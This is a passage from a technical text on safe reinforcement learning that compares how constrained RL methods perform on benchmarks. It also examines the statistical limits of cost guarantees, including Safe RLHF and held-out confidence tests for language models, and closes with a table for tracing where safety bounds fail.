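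| Method | How it handles costs | Settings within the limit (of 24) | Highest average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | Limits the size of each policy change | 20 | 32.5 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with less overshoot | 19 | 26.5 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 17 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 36.3 |
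| PPOCost | Uses a fixed penalty weight of 1 | 12 | 418.0 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 6 | 480.5 |
| PPO | Ignores costs | 3 | 1,244.7 |

The first five methods exceeded the limit in 27 of 120 settings, but by more than 10% in only six. Methods that steer towards a limit tend to end up just above or below it, and a policy whose true average equals the limit will pass about half of such tests. The fixed penalty did far worse on some tasks.

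In three settings, even the method that ignores costs stayed within the limit, so doing so was no achievement there. In the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot has to walk without certain feet touching the ground, five methods kept the cost below 2 but earned almost no reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that rewards also fell to near zero for every method on two tasks with a limit of 20. A test of harm therefore has to report task value as well.

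Final averages also leave out what happens during learning. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four of the methods throughout training. On a task with a speed limit, all four met the cost limit at the end, but three exceeded it along the way. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the cost limit itself.

The average side-effect cost of ten trained policies may differ greatly from the cost of the one the owner receives. If nine policies have a cost of 20 and the tenth has a cost of 60, the average is 24 and the method passes. Rare accidents can also make the test results for a single policy misleading. Suppose a policy has a cost of 22 in most runs but 1,000 in one run out of 200, for a true average of 26.9. There is a 53% chance that 128 test runs include no such accident, in which case the measured average would be 22 and the policy would appear safe. Many tests are even smaller. *Online Optimization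 for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses three trained policies and 20 test runs for each.

Discounting can also confuse the comparison, because the benchmark trains with γ = 0.99 but applies its limit to undiscounted cost. If harm is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, a discounted total of 25 corresponds to an undiscounted total of 250, so a policy with a proven discounted bound of 25 could still exceed the benchmark's limit by a factor of ten.

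### Constrained fine-tuning of language models

Developers have applied the same constrained problem to language models. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the run ends after that action. In Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. The developer trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmfulness comparisons, then maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this limit as a relaxation of a limit on the cost of the outputs themselves, adopted for feasibility.

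Safe RLHF has no guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one by means of a held-out test:

1. Set aside some of the prompts for testing.
2. Train on the rest, with a stricter limit that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.
3. Generate responses to the held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence limit on their average cost.
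4. Return the model if this is at or below the threshold. Otherwise return "no solution found".

With m held-out prompts, a standard deviation of s and an allowed failure probability of 10%, the upper limit is about the average plus 1.28s/√m. For 4,000 prompts and s = 5, it is 0.1 above the average. The theorem guarantees that the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose expected cost is above the threshold. It requires independent samples, the same distribution of prompts in use as in the test, and a normally distributed average, though Hoeffding's inequality can replace the last assumption if scores are bounded.

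In 30 trials, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. By the calculation used for runs without failures, this supports a failure rate below 9.5%, just enough for the claimed 10% if the trials were independent, which is doubtful because they used resampled data. Every candidate also passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show whether that test catches bad models. In another experiment, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest of five thresholds, while the new method met all five. Each threshold had only one trial, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is too few to estimate a failure rate.

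The guarantee limits the average score that a learned cost model gives to responses over a set of prompts, but not the score of the worst response. If 99% of responses score −5 and 1% score +100, the average is −3.95, well below a threshold of 0, yet a million prompts produce 10,000 very harmful responses. If the responses scoring +100 go to users seeking harmful answers, and those users grow to half of the traffic, the average rises to 47.5. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only the average.

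The cost model can also be wrong, and the held-out test would not detect the error because it uses the same model for scoring. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because the training objective depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change any prediction, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

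They did use GPT-4 as a separate judge on 100 new prompts. It rated their model as more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 and less harmless on 29. This is some evidence of improvement, but comparing two models doesn't measure how often either one gives harmful responses. A more direct test would have people label 600 randomly chosen responses as harmful or not, which would measure the share of harmful responses on that set of prompts to within five percentage points.

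An owner who receives a finished model can run the held-out test on it, but if the model fails, the method offers no way to fix it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that algorithms of this type can certify the solutions they return but cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a policy does more harm than its bound allows, the pattern of harm often suggests which assumption to check first.

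| Symptom | Likely broken assumption | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is over budget from the first day | The transition probabilities are right | Compare how often each outcome occurs with the model's predictions |
| The discounted total is within budget but the raw count is high | Harm comes early in a run | Plot harm by step and recount without discounting |
| Nearly all harm falls on a few days | Runs are independent | Treat each day as one observation and look for a shared cause |
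| The same state and action are sometimes harmful and sometimes not | The state contains every relevant feature | Compare the surroundings and earlier steps of harmful and harmless runs |
| Harm rises months after a clean test | Conditions in use match those in the test | Compare the current mix of starts, tasks or prompts with the test's |
| Measured harm is low but people complain | The cost function or sensor registers all harm | Plant known harms and have people inspect random runs |
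| The method passes on average but this policy fails | The guarantee covers this policy | Find out whether the proof is about a mixture, then test what will actually run |
| Harm is near zero and so is the work done | A limit on harm is enough | Measure task value against a policy known to do the task |
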